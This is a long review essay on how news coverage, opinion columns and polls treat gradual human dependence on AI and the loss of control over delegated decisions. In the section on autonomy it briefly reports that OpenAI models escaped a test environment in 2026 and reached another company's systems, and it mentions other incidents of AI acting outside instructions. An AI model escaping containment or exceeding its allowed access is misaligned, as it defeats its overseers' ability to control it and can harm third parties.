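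The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the harms described in each article, which produced 47,731 one-sentence summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. It recognized some categories better than others, so the researchers compared regions only on the six broad categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases they had identified by hand.

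| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, deception, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | emotional harm, loss of human qualities, over-reliance |
| Content safety | 8.3% | abusive, sexual or violent material |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, collapse of civilisation |
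| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use, mining |

An article could fall into several categories. The percentages also exclude most AI articles, because GPT-4o found no harm in them to summarise. Articles about existential risk make up less than 3% of everything the researchers downloaded.

Over-reliance belongs to the cognitive category. Allaham and colleagues define it as relying on AI in ways that undermine human judgement, critical thinking and decision-making, which is close to the benefits office's dependence. But the category also includes harm to mental health and the loss of qualities such as creativity, so the 14.2% figure does not measure concern about dependence alone. The 1,060 hand-sorted summaries give a better idea, as ten concerned over-reliance, 38 existential risk and 140 economic harm. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between ten and 38 is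 too wide to be chance.

Other parts of the subject are spread across several categories. One summary warns that AI may develop financial mechanisms too sophisticated for anyone to understand, so that people lose control of the financial system. This is almost exactly loss of control over delegated decisions, but it is classed as an economic risk. Automated decision-making in areas such as social scoring comes under "operational misuse", which accounts for 57 of the hand-sorted summaries but is left out of the regional comparison because GPT-4o sorted its parent category poorly. Fears that AI systems will escape control and start wars are classed as existential risks. Someone who added up several of these categories could find a fair amount of concern about delegation, while someone who looked only at over-reliance would find almost none.

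The emphasis varied by region and by outlets' political leaning. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East and was rarest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Cognitive risks showed the opposite pattern in Europe, where left-leaning outlets raised them in 20.6% of articles, compared with 10.8% for the outlets rated least biased. However, left-leaning outlets supplied only a fortieth of the European sample.

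The researchers' published instructions contain an error that affects the category people quote most, existential threats. Its definition is a copy of the one for ethical risks and describes unequal access to AI. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name, since it still found 95% of the existential cases that the researchers had identified. About a quarter of the summaries it labeled existential did not belong in that category.

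### Narratives, topics and tone

News about AI surged in 2023, and 46% of articles about generative AI, which produces text and images, were negative, according to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), the university's summary of work by one of its professors and her co-authors. That work, *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* by Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), describes the four narratives already mentioned: existential risk, acceleration, immediate harms, and a balance between existential and immediate risks. In the immediate harms narrative, the problems are deepfake pornography, unequal access and environmental damage, and talk of distant catastrophe is a distraction from them. Commentators have argued at length over whether it is.

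Gilardi and colleagues propose these narratives as a subject for research and do not report how many articles use each one. Their definitions help explain why slow dependence is hard to classify. In the existential narrative, people lose control because the machine improves. The benefits office would have lost control even if its software had never improved, because its staff got worse. The examples of present harm do not cover this case either, since each has an identifiable victim now.

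Anthis and colleagues drew their categories from the texts. Software found clusters of words, and the researchers named each cluster. Their newspaper collection holds 371,312 articles, from which they kept only the sentences close to a term such as "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence", an average of 84 words per article.

The newspaper clusters the researchers present include bias, misinformation, job replacement, mental health and the Hollywood strike. None concerns dependence or over-reliance. The closest, "human input", groups expressions such as "human intervention" and "human involvement". The researchers present only a selection of clusters, so one about dependence could exist among the rest. Their narrow extracts may also have missed some discussion of dependence, because a reporter may name the software in the first paragraph and describe its effect on staff in the tenth. However,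 when the researchers used whole articles, they got similar results with fewer topics specific to AI.

Newspapers seem to find components of AI and campaigns easy to report. Their articles dealt more with components, such as smart speakers, and less with social issues than Twitter posts did. In the newspaper clusters, the fear of catastrophe appears as a topic about campaigns, with "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" close to "campaign to stop". Campaigners, like the 2009 panel, give reporters people to quote and events to attend.

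A negative tone is weak evidence of worry about AI in particular. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other topics, all published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers asked two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. North American stories about AI leaned towards risk, scepticism, exploitation and greed, and away from progress and cooperation.

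But North American news was more negative in general, not only about AI. An estimated 33.1% of its articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of its other articles. In the other regions, no more than 15% of the AI articles were negative. North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. Most of the extra caution therefore goes with the generally negative tone of the region's journalism. The region's coverage of AI was more favorable in health care and finance than in politics and entertainment, although health care and finance are among the fields where people are most likely to hand over important decisions.

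### A prime minister's chatbot and a virtual minister

In 2025 two governments gave reporters concrete stories about delegation to AI. The first began in August, when Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often asked chatbots such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. He might ask what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. *The Guardian* reported the criticism that followed under a headline that included the words "We didn't vote for ChatGPT", a quote from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University.

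In that report Kristersson makes the decisions and the chatbot only advises. His spokesman played down even the advice, calling it a rough guide. The report is mainly about accountability. Voters can remove Kristersson but have no control over the companies that shape a chatbot's answers, and Dignum argued that those answers reflect the views of the people who built it. The report also covers confidentiality. A computer scientist warned against typing in sensitive information, and the spokesman replied that nobody did. *The Guardian* also quoted a much ruder editorial from the newspaper *Aftonbladet*.

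Dignum came close to describing slow dependence when she said that the more Kristersson relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk that he would trust it too much. She called this a slippery slope. The report does not discuss how he would stop using AI, perhaps because a prime minister can obviously close an app. It is harder to know whether his advisers could still produce a good second opinion after some years of such reliance. The headline was only about Kristersson, but he had also said that his colleagues used AI in their daily work, which may be the more important fact for anyone worried about dependence.

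The second story came in September, when Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a cabinet that included Diella, a virtual assistant depicted as a woman in traditional dress. Diella had already been helping people get official documents through a government website. Reuters reported that the assistant would now manage and award all public contracts, and quoted Rama's promise that tenders would become completely free of corruption.

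According to the announcement, Diella, Albania's virtual minister, will itself decide who wins public contracts. Reuters reported that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk that someone could manipulate the system. It raised accountability by quoting a Facebook user, who predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would be blamed. Later reports covered a constitutional dispute, in which the opposition challenged the appointment and a presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The decree settles who must answer for Diella but gives no one a way to tell a bad contract award from a good one.

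*The Guardian* reported that ministries would give up the choice of winning bidders step by step. These first reports did not cover how ministries might take that choice back, or whether officials who had stopped assessing bids would still know how to do it. That is understandable, since officials still had those skills when the plan was announced. In the benefits office, the question of whether staff still knew how to do the work became decisive only after years of retirements and staff cuts, when there would have been no press conference to prompt a reporter to ask about it.

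The two reports may even have made the smaller event look like the larger one. Diella's title suggested a complete transfer of power, but a prime minister remained legally responsible for the system. Many journalists also followed Rama in calling it "she", and researchers have tested in experiments how such wording affects readers. The Swedish story concerned a habit that had no title or decree behind it, and such habits can spread through a government without anyone deciding that they should.

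### No date, no culprit, no picture

Both stories had an event on a particular day and a politician to criticise, and the Albanian one also had a striking picture. Slow dependence usually has none of these, so it makes weak news for much the same reasons it would make a weak film. For example, nobody could name the day when the caseworkers in the benefits office lost the ability to decide a claim.

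Some of the counts fit this explanation. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how five kinds of source discussed language models in health between December 2022 and December 2024. The sample included 2,254 articles from American news outlets. Of these, 74.9% were episodic, meaning they concerned particular people, places or events, and 31.5% were thematic, meaning they discussed a wider trend or its social context. Some articles were both. News was still the most thematic of the five sources, ahead of research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit.

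In the same study, Zhou and colleagues found that 61.5% of the news articles mentioned risks to individuals, so the study does not show that journalists ignore the subject. Common examples of these risks include relying too heavily on AI for decisions and losing professional skills, but the category also includes effects on employment. The researchers did not count the examples separately, so the share of articles that mention over-reliance could be anywhere from very small to quite large.

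Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Their share of everything the newspaper published rose from 0.31% to 7.70% over that period. Shen used software to identify recurring topics in the articles and matched these to seven types of risk from a catalogue compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Four of the seven yielded a usable daily measure of news, but the type that covers over-reliance and loss of human agency did not. Shen had expected this type of risk to have little in common across firms, because many such incidents concern a single organisation, product or user.

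The daily measure labelled "misinformation" peaked mostly when governments acted on AI, for instance when the European Union passed its AI Act or an American president signed an executive order. The peaks show that a label can be a poor guide to the articles behind it, since a reader who saw only the label would think the newspaper had been writing about fake news.

The explanation fits job losses less well. They too can be gradual and have no single culprit, yet economic risks, of which job losses are the main example, appeared in about a quarter of the articles that Allaham and colleagues analysed. Job losses may get more coverage than dependence because employers announce redundancies on particular days, statistical offices publish unemployment figures every month, and unions speak for the people affected. No statistical office publishes the number of government departments that could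 still do their work without software, a figure that would give journalists a regular reason to cover dependence.

The more dramatic fear, a takeover by machines, did not dominate the news either. Existential risks appeared in only 7.2% of the articles that reported harms, even though a takeover has an obvious villain and films have supplied the pictures. Shen's category for system failures and safety also produced no daily measure. A takeover, however sudden it would be, has no date because it has not happened. Environmental harm came last among the six categories, although data centres already exist, have owners and are easy to photograph. A date, a culprit and a picture evidently help a story, but they do not determine how much coverage a risk receives.

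Coverage of over-reliance on AI looks scarce partly because of how researchers sort harms. In a news story about the benefits office, the cut from forty caseworkers to twelve would count as an economic risk, and the wrongful refusals of people with one illness would count as discrimination. Only a sentence saying that staff could no longer decide claims themselves would count as over-reliance, and an editor short of space might well remove it. News stories may therefore describe dependence on AI more often than they name it.

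The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of software that scored them for risk. Allaham and colleagues note that investigative journalists helped to expose the affair. It gave reporters material that gradually growing dependence on AI does not, including families willing to be named and, in January 2021, the resignation of the government. A researcher sorting news stories by topic would file most of the coverage under discrimination or fundamental rights, although it describes an institution that trusted a system's judgement and failed for years to correct it.

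### From articles to readers

Fast and Horvitz used *The New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion because no other collection of texts went back as far. To test whether the trend held elsewhere, they trained software on the tagged paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a discussion website. The theme of loss of control became more common there too, which suggests that it was not peculiar to one newspaper's editors. But Reddit's users were not typical of the public, and the result does not show whether they took the idea from the news, from films or from the public warnings that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were giving at the time.

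Counts of articles also leave out how people read them. Most of these studies give every article equal weight, whether it mentions a risk in one sentence or investigates it at length, and whether millions of people read it or hardly anybody did. Readers of the same report on Diella could have come away amused, alarmed or hopeful that corruption would fall. Readers also influence coverage, because editors choose stories they expect their readers to care about.

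Research has done little to connect public attitudes to AI with news coverage of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on what the public thinks of AI. Nearly 60% used surveys and 3.2% analysed news media, though the search terms favoured surveys, so the true imbalance is probably smaller. Among the content analyses, *The Wall Street Journal* series ends in December 2025 and the other samples end in 2024 or earlier, so none covers the 2026 incidents in which AI systems made headlines by acting outside their instructions.

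Readers may know a theme from their own lives even if the news rarely covers it, as they do with small forms of dependence. How rarely newspapers mention over-reliance is therefore a poor guide to how many people would recognise the worry if an interviewer asked about it.

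## How commentators argue about the concern

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Columnists were still replying weeks later, and some thought he had picked the wrong danger and that people should worry more about the decisions they hand to AI every day. His warning was part of the reason opinion pages discussed this more gradual danger that autumn.

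Opinion writers usually say who is at fault and what should be done, so their framing is easier to identify than in news reports. Their columns do not show how many readers agree. Five positions recur, and one writer may hold several.

| Position | The problem | Who is to blame | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence is the real danger | People hand over decisions because the results look better | Almost everyone, or competition | Keep human skills in use and track what AI decides |
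| Dependence on tools is ordinary | Nostalgia, or careless use | The careless user | Learn to use the tool well |
| Talk of AI taking control hides human choices | Organisations deploy AI recklessly, then speak as if it had acted alone | Companies, managers and officials | Name the people responsible and hold them to account |
| The warnings serve AI companies | The industry sets the terms of the debate | The companies, and journalists who trust them | Challenge the story and regulate present conduct |
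| Rivalry leaves no choice | Another country may get ahead | The rival, and critics at home who cause delay | Delegate faster |

### Dependence without a hostile machine

In *AI may not take over the world*, a column for the Israeli news site Ynet, Hochman (2026) imagines an AI system called Solomon that has no consciousness and no wish to rule. People ask it to solve problems and click "Accept" each time. Tel Aviv's city hall asks how to cut congestion by a fifth, the health ministry asks how to reduce smoking, and both plans work. Solomon then proposes automatic speed limits in cars to halve road deaths, and a ban on driving to eliminate them. Its plan against terrorism requires access to people's messages, locations and purchases, and a version that respects privacy would be 40% less effective.

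Nobody in Hochman's story has to be malicious or even stupid. Refusing Solomon's advice means accepting deaths that it could have prevented, and few politicians would want to defend that. Hochman blames people's love of absolute goals and their reluctance to think about what they must give up to reach them. But Solomon's users learn that they will lose their privacy before they accept, and they could still refuse. The staff of the benefits office were worse off, because they could no longer tell when benefits had been wrongly refused. Hochman also writes that people need only teach the machine that destroying them is an excellent solution, which brings back a version of the killer robot that the column set out to replace.

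Duvenaud's essay for *The Guardian* puts less weight on anyone's judgement. In the *Guardian Weekly* version, *Will AI make us obsolete?*, Duvenaud (2025) calls obsolescence "what happens by default" if AI and robotics keep improving. Businesses may struggle to justify hiring people, and those who keep their jobs will spend more of the day accepting an assistant's suggestions. *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, where he holds a chair, lists his four remedies: tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise, and learning to steer civilisation. A statistical office could start the tracking next year, but nobody knows how to do the last. Organising could also become a burden. Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours includes the prediction that people whose only income comes from the state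 might have to become something like full-time activists to protect it.

Other writers treat dependence as a failure of character. In *The End of Man*, a column for the conservative magazine *The New American*, Whitehead and Whitehead (2026) locate the danger in people who stop thinking and taking responsibility. Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* columnist, similarly describes the risk as "we stop trying" in Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI*, but insists that people still have control over how automation shapes their lives. Willpower would be the remedy for laziness, but Duvenaud thinks the cause is competition, in which case a conscientious caseworker who checks every file will miss her targets.

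Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* plays down superintelligence and warns instead about incomplete systems that pursue narrow objectives. It points out that AI needs electricity, cooling and chips, so people could usually stop a hostile machine by cutting the power. That may be a fair answer to fears of a robot uprising, but it does not address dependence on AI, as Kurzweil's point about switching off ordinary computers shows.

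It is hard to persuade people to accept any of these remedies because technology is convenient. Skidelsky (2024), in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI*, cites the journalist Misha Glenny, who ranked "network dependency" with weapons of mass destruction, global warming and pandemics as a modern horseman of the apocalypse. Skidelsky observes that people become more aware of such dangers every day, yet almost nobody will give up what technology promises.

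Some critics think a gradual loss of control is unlikely. Jedlička, for instance, argues that the prediction leaves out the social mechanisms by which people resist. Others, according to 80,000 Hours, think such a loss may well happen but would not be so bad. This second objection is harder to answer with evidence because it is about whether people should mind the outcome.

### Tools that people can put down

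Machajewski (2026), in *Nobody Misses Being Lost*, compares AI to satellite navigation to reassure university teachers who worry about students losing skills. He accepts that satellite navigation left some people with less practice at using maps. But people who relied on paper maps also got lost, stopped on the hard shoulder and knocked on strangers' doors at night. Navigation apps made travel easier for people who could not read a map or speak the local language, and they helped emergency services arrive sooner. He suggests that a teacher who bans AI to protect students' critical thinking is considering only the loss of skill and overlooking the benefits of AI.

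Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the position at length in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. That pace would give people time to adapt, but experienced workers would also retire during those decades, which is how the benefits office lost most of its skills.

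A more popular argument is that people have always worried about new tools. Wrong Speak Publishing's *Is It Really AI That’s Making You Dumb?* lists fears about writing, printing, newspapers, calculators and television, and its subtitle suggests that "it's a 'you' problem". The list shows that societies survived these inventions, but not that the fears were false. Socrates may have been right that writing weakens memory, and most people would still rather have books. The essay reaches no verdict on smartphones.

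Archer (2026), in *How to Use AI So It Doesn't Make You Stupid*, agrees that nobody wants to go back to stone axes, but asks what happens when the effort a tool saves is thinking. The Independent Singapore's *The AI shortcut* argues that search engines still left people to compare sources and decide which to trust, while a chatbot can do that for them.

The same article describes three studies of how people performed after losing access to AI. Doctors who had used it for three months to find polyps during colonoscopies found fewer once they worked without it. In a study by Grace Liu and colleagues, people who had practised for an American university entrance test with an AI assistant later had more trouble answering questions without it, and skipped more of them, than people who had never used it. Alp Sungu and colleagues found a similar effect among secondary-school students doing mathematics.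 These studies are more useful than an argument about calculators because they measured how people did without the tool. But they tested individuals, who can practise again, while an institution may have nobody left to teach the skill.

People can easily stop relying on maps and calculators. A driver who follows a bad route finds out within the hour and can ask someone for directions. Schools still teach arithmetic, so many people can spot an absurd answer from a calculator. But a caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefits claim may never hear about the mistake, and the benefits office has no one else to ask. Whether people can stop using a tool therefore depends less on how capable it is than on whether they notice its mistakes and keep another way of doing the work.

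ScienceAlert's *Over-Reliance on AI May Harm Your Cognitive Ability, Experts Warn* points out that everyone depends on doctors, engineers and financial advisers, but people do not leave all their thinking to one person, and they consider whom to trust. They lose some of that protection when a single chatbot acts as doctor, adviser and editor. Psychiatric Times' *Are Chatbots Dumbing Us Down?* notes that automation bias affects professionals too, so training does not fully replace that protection.

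Michael Gerlich, a professor at the Swiss Business School, recommends working on a problem alone first and then asking AI for feedback. A student can do that, but a caseworker with a long queue probably cannot. Institutions can sometimes reverse course for everyone. Psychiatric Times reports that Sweden moved away from large-scale digital classrooms because of concern about reading comprehension. When it did so, Sweden still had teachers who could teach from books.

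### The people who delegate

Some commentators object to any sentence in which AI "takes" control, because it leaves out the people who handed control over. In the benefits office, a director bought the software, managers cut the staff, and a supplier wrote the rules into code.

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, trace part of the problem to the word "autonomy". They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. If two companies tie, the program could ask its owner to choose, or it could pick one itself, alphabetically or at random. Engineers would call the program that picks for itself more autonomous, meaning that it decides what to do while it runs, based on the data it receives, without a person stepping in. Human autonomy is the capacity to choose and act freely, and it makes people answerable to moral rules. Newspaper readers who hear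 that a machine is autonomous tend to think of human autonomy, and they infer that the machine has its own interests and that programming will not be enough to control it.

Machines that are autonomous in the engineers' sense can still surprise people. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that this happens because people lack information, such as what data the machine has received, and that the machine's programming and physical parts limit the surprises. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may not know which way it will turn next, but can be sure that it will not fly.

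Johnson and Verdicchio call the other part of the problem "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people whose decisions shape an AI system. They count those people as part of the system, along with the institutions that give its results meaning. A military drone may select its own targets, but somebody decides to launch it, and governments decide whether its strike is an act of war. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a case in which a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a child, and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who gave the dog the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles.

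Their argument about physical and programmed limits has become much less convincing. In 2017 they could reassure readers that a Microsoft chatbot that had learned racial slurs on Twitter had not also learned to use internet banking. Developers now give AI agents broad access to computers, and Hochman recounts how OpenAI models escaped a test environment in 2026 and reached another company's systems. Limiting a machine to the parts people gave it offers little reassurance when those parts include an internet connection. Their argument about responsibility is still more convincing, since people chose the task, the tools and the safeguards.

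But identifying the person who delegated a decision does not give that person a way to take it back. Everyone knows who runs the benefits office, but she still depends on the software too much to switch it off. Johnson and Verdicchio describe how such a situation could begin. They write that people pay less attention to a machine once it works without them, and so find it harder to predict. The third position therefore corrects the first position's mistake of blaming everyone, but it does not show that dependence is harmless.

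Recent arguments are more political. In the conference slides *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) argues that mystifying AI may help increase inequality and, with it, political instability. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* distinguishes machines' engineered autonomy from human autonomy, which it regards as a value that has shaped the law of liberal democracies.

Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) attacks the word "intelligence" instead. It argues that organisations have recklessly put unintelligent systems in charge of important matters. In one example, an AI search tool confirmed a con artist's claim that he played for the San Francisco 49ers, because he had spread it across the internet. Although the column shares Johnson and Verdicchio's view, it also criticises "unintelligent agents" that make "consequential decisions", which is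 the kind of wording they wanted to avoid.

### Whether warnings serve the companies

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect*, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of human extinction and that journalists let it set the terms of the debate. His example is a September 2026 BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%, and the presenter could only express astonishment. Ball wants critics to challenge the framing instead of disputing the number.

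Commentators on more than one side of politics suspect that warnings about AI serve the industry's interests. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, a column for the conservative site Hot Air, calls the warnings an attempt to create an industry cartel that is too big to fail. Strom still thinks AI is dangerous, mainly because it could give a few people control over information.

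These columns revive an argument from 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it neglected the harm AI was already doing. In June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. It also claimed that such talk distracts from present harms, a claim researchers have since tested in experiments.

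Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collect ways AI companies could gain from talk of extinction. It makes their technology sound powerful, which helps them attract investors and staff. It also gives executives influence over regulators. It may lead to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and draw attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. Media companies gain too, because drama attracts readers and pessimists sound clever.

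A list of possible gains does not show that the warnings produced them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in generative AI funding to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They also note that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside executives. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so people who judge arguments by the interests behind them will discount this paper too.

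Companies also stand to lose from warnings about AI. Random Lengths News reports that share prices fell amid the warnings of autumn 2026. In *Why AI's Biggest Problem May Be Its Own Rhetoric*, Donway (2026) blames industry leaders' talk of "digital minds" and "superintelligence" for the public's deepest fears about AI. Donway thinks this rhetoric is turning the public against the industry, while Ball sees much the same rhetoric as a successful sales pitch. A call to slow down, such as some company heads made that September, could protect a leading company's position or lose it customers. Nobody has added up these gains and losses, so the argument from self-interest is a reason to treat the warnings with caution, but it remains unproven.

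The argument that AI companies' warnings are marketing is even weaker against warnings about slow dependence. Saying that a product could end the world at least makes it sound powerful. Telling customers that they will forget how to work without it is an odd way to advertise it, although their dependence would be good for business. In TechRadar's *Skills you stop exercising are going to go away*, an Anthropic engineer warns against "cognitive surrender" and says that a human has to take responsibility for AI coding projects. A suspicious reader could find a motive here too, since the advice moves responsibility from the supplier to the customer. But if a reader can find a motive behind any statement, finding one doesn't help them judge whether the statement is true.

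In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023) answered the *Nature* editorial by arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 with seven people aboard after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights is only a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species.

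So people who want to dismiss the danger need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. Price also expects people with interests at stake to attack the motives of anyone who raises an alarm. He thinks good procedures should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. Ball would presumably reply that commercial interest does affect credibility, and Price's exception allows for that. That reply applies less well to academics with no product to sell.

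Price considers the objection that his rule would let anyone forbid anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. But those probabilities come from expert judgement, and the two sides disagree partly about whether to trust the experts. The rule is also awkward to apply to slow dependence on AI. If thousands of benefits offices irreversibly lost the ability to decide claims, the disaster would be very large, but each director who buys the software is responsible only for her own office, where the harm would be modest.

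### Rivalry with other countries

Some commentators accept that delegation carries risks but still want more of it, and sooner. Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that the greatest risk was Chinese dominance of AI. He wanted the West to drive AI into its economy and society as fast as it could. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", urged wider use of AI in federal agencies and the armed forces.

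The case is strongest in war. If one side waits for a person to approve every missile interception and the other does not, the cautious side may lose before its restraint does any good. One country's restraint would then change who wins without changing how much people delegate.

Duvenaud accepts that competition has this power, which is why he worries. Introducing their interview, Wiblin summarises Duvenaud's view that democracy grew out of competition between nations rather than moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. Once AI can do the work and the fighting, the same competition no longer protects citizens. Competition is then one cause of losing control, so pointing to it cannot answer the fear. A government that says competition leaves it no choice but to delegate is admitting that it has already lost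 control of that decision.

The argument from rivalry also applies to far fewer cases than its supporters claim. Air defence crews may have only seconds to act, but a benefits office is not competing with a foreign power. A country can lead the world in AI models and still pay six caseworkers to stay in practice. And a government that cannot tell when its systems are wrong has a weakness that an enemy could exploit. These points do not settle the military cases, where the side that takes longer to check decisions may lose before the checking proves worthwhile. An agreement between rivals would help there, if each could verify that the other was keeping a person in charge.

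According to Swoboda and colleagues, *Nature*'s editors argued in 2023 that talk of an all-powerful machine itself drives countries to compete for one.

### Control over one's own work

Businesses have a more practical worry about foreign AI, which is that they will rely on infrastructure that another country controls. In a Deloitte survey, 66% of business and IT leaders were at least moderately concerned about this. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the figure and argues that control often means something more immediate than the fate of humanity. It begins with Formula 1 drivers who want control of their own cars and complain that AI now helps determine when their engines deploy power.

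American voters tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control, though the pollster does not give the margin. On this reading, workers and business leaders do not separate the two concerns. Workers want to know what say they will have over what they produce and who will profit from it. Young Americans in the pollster's focus groups feared that AI was shifting power from employees to employers. Among business owners and executives, 86% wanted full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use, and 56% worried that competitors would benefit from models trained on their organisation's data.

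The executives and the workers both talk about "control", but they may want opposite things. A director with full control of her software can cut the staff from forty to twelve. The twenty-eight caseworkers who left lost control when they received their notices, years before she found that she could not switch the software off.

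## Which decisions people say they would leave to AI

People who tell pollsters they worry about losing control to AI may be thinking of robots, losing their jobs or being refused benefits. Questions about particular decisions are less vague. Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI should decide who gets a loan, which prisoners are released and what a medical scan shows. In each case, only a minority would let AI decide alone, but the size of that minority depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

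### Loans, jobs, college places, parole and medical care

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, has surveyed American adults three times since October 2024. In the latest wave, 5,154 people answered online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. According to Rutgers' summary of the results, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone whom to hire, who gets a loan or a college place, which prisoners to parole and which patients to treat first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI to have no role.

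Others would accept a human final say, where AI may advise but a person decides. The share was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. In both cases, more people wanted to keep AI out altogether than wanted its advice. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that people are somewhat comfortable with a role for AI as long as it does not make the final call, but this is true of only some of them. A politician who promises a human final say is therefore offering a compromise rather than the most popular answer. On parole, the three answers add up to less than 90%, and the remaining people were presumably unsure.

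The sample is not random, because the respondents had volunteered for online surveys. The researchers set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, then weighted the answers to match the population on these and other characteristics, including education and internet use. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the researchers did not measure. People who fill in surveys for a market research company are probably more at ease with software than people who don't, so the true share willing to let AI decide may be even smaller.

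The previous summer's wave gave a similar result. Rutgers surveyed 5,139 adults across the country and 1,728 New Jersey residents. *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (ROI-NJ, 2025), a business news report, put the share of New Jersey residents who would give AI the final decision on the same five matters at 7% to 9%. Comparing one state in 2025 with the whole country in 2026 can't establish a trend, but these results show no sign that people are quickly becoming more willing to let AI decide.

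### How the question changes the answer

In a late June 2026 poll of 1,126 adult citizens by the polling company YouGov, a quarter said they would definitely or probably let AI decide whether to approve them for a mortgage or loan without human oversight. The share was less than half as large in the Rutgers survey, which began a week later. Both samples came from online volunteers, so the sampling is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

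The answer options probably explain more of the difference between the two surveys. YouGov asked people how willing they would be to leave the decision to AI, while the Rutgers survey also offered the option of AI assisting without making the final call. Someone who would accept an automated approval but prefer a loan officer might answer "probably" in the YouGov survey and choose AI assistance in the Rutgers one. YouGov also asked people about their own application, and those who expect to be approved may mainly want a quick answer.

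In YouGov's survey, loan decisions were among those people were most willing to leave to AI, just behind negotiating the price of a major purchase and handling phone calls and messages (28% each). But 65% said they definitely would not let AI fly their plane without human oversight, and 55% said the same about deciding whether they got a job. Among workers, 61% definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a colleague lost their job. Among parents, 58% definitely would not let it decide their child's medical treatment. People seem more open to AI when a mistake would cost them money than when it could kill them or put them out of work, although being refused a mortgage can also be serious.

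Calling the AI a supervisor may also affect people's answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-dial telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether people would take a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Eighty per cent were unwilling and 15% willing. YouGov asked workers whether they would let AI assign their daily tasks and set their schedule, without calling it a supervisor, and only 31% said they definitely would not. The two figures are not fully comparable, because YouGov's leaves out everyone who answered "probably not". But people may well object less to scheduling software than to losing a human boss, to whom they could explain, for example, that a child is ill.

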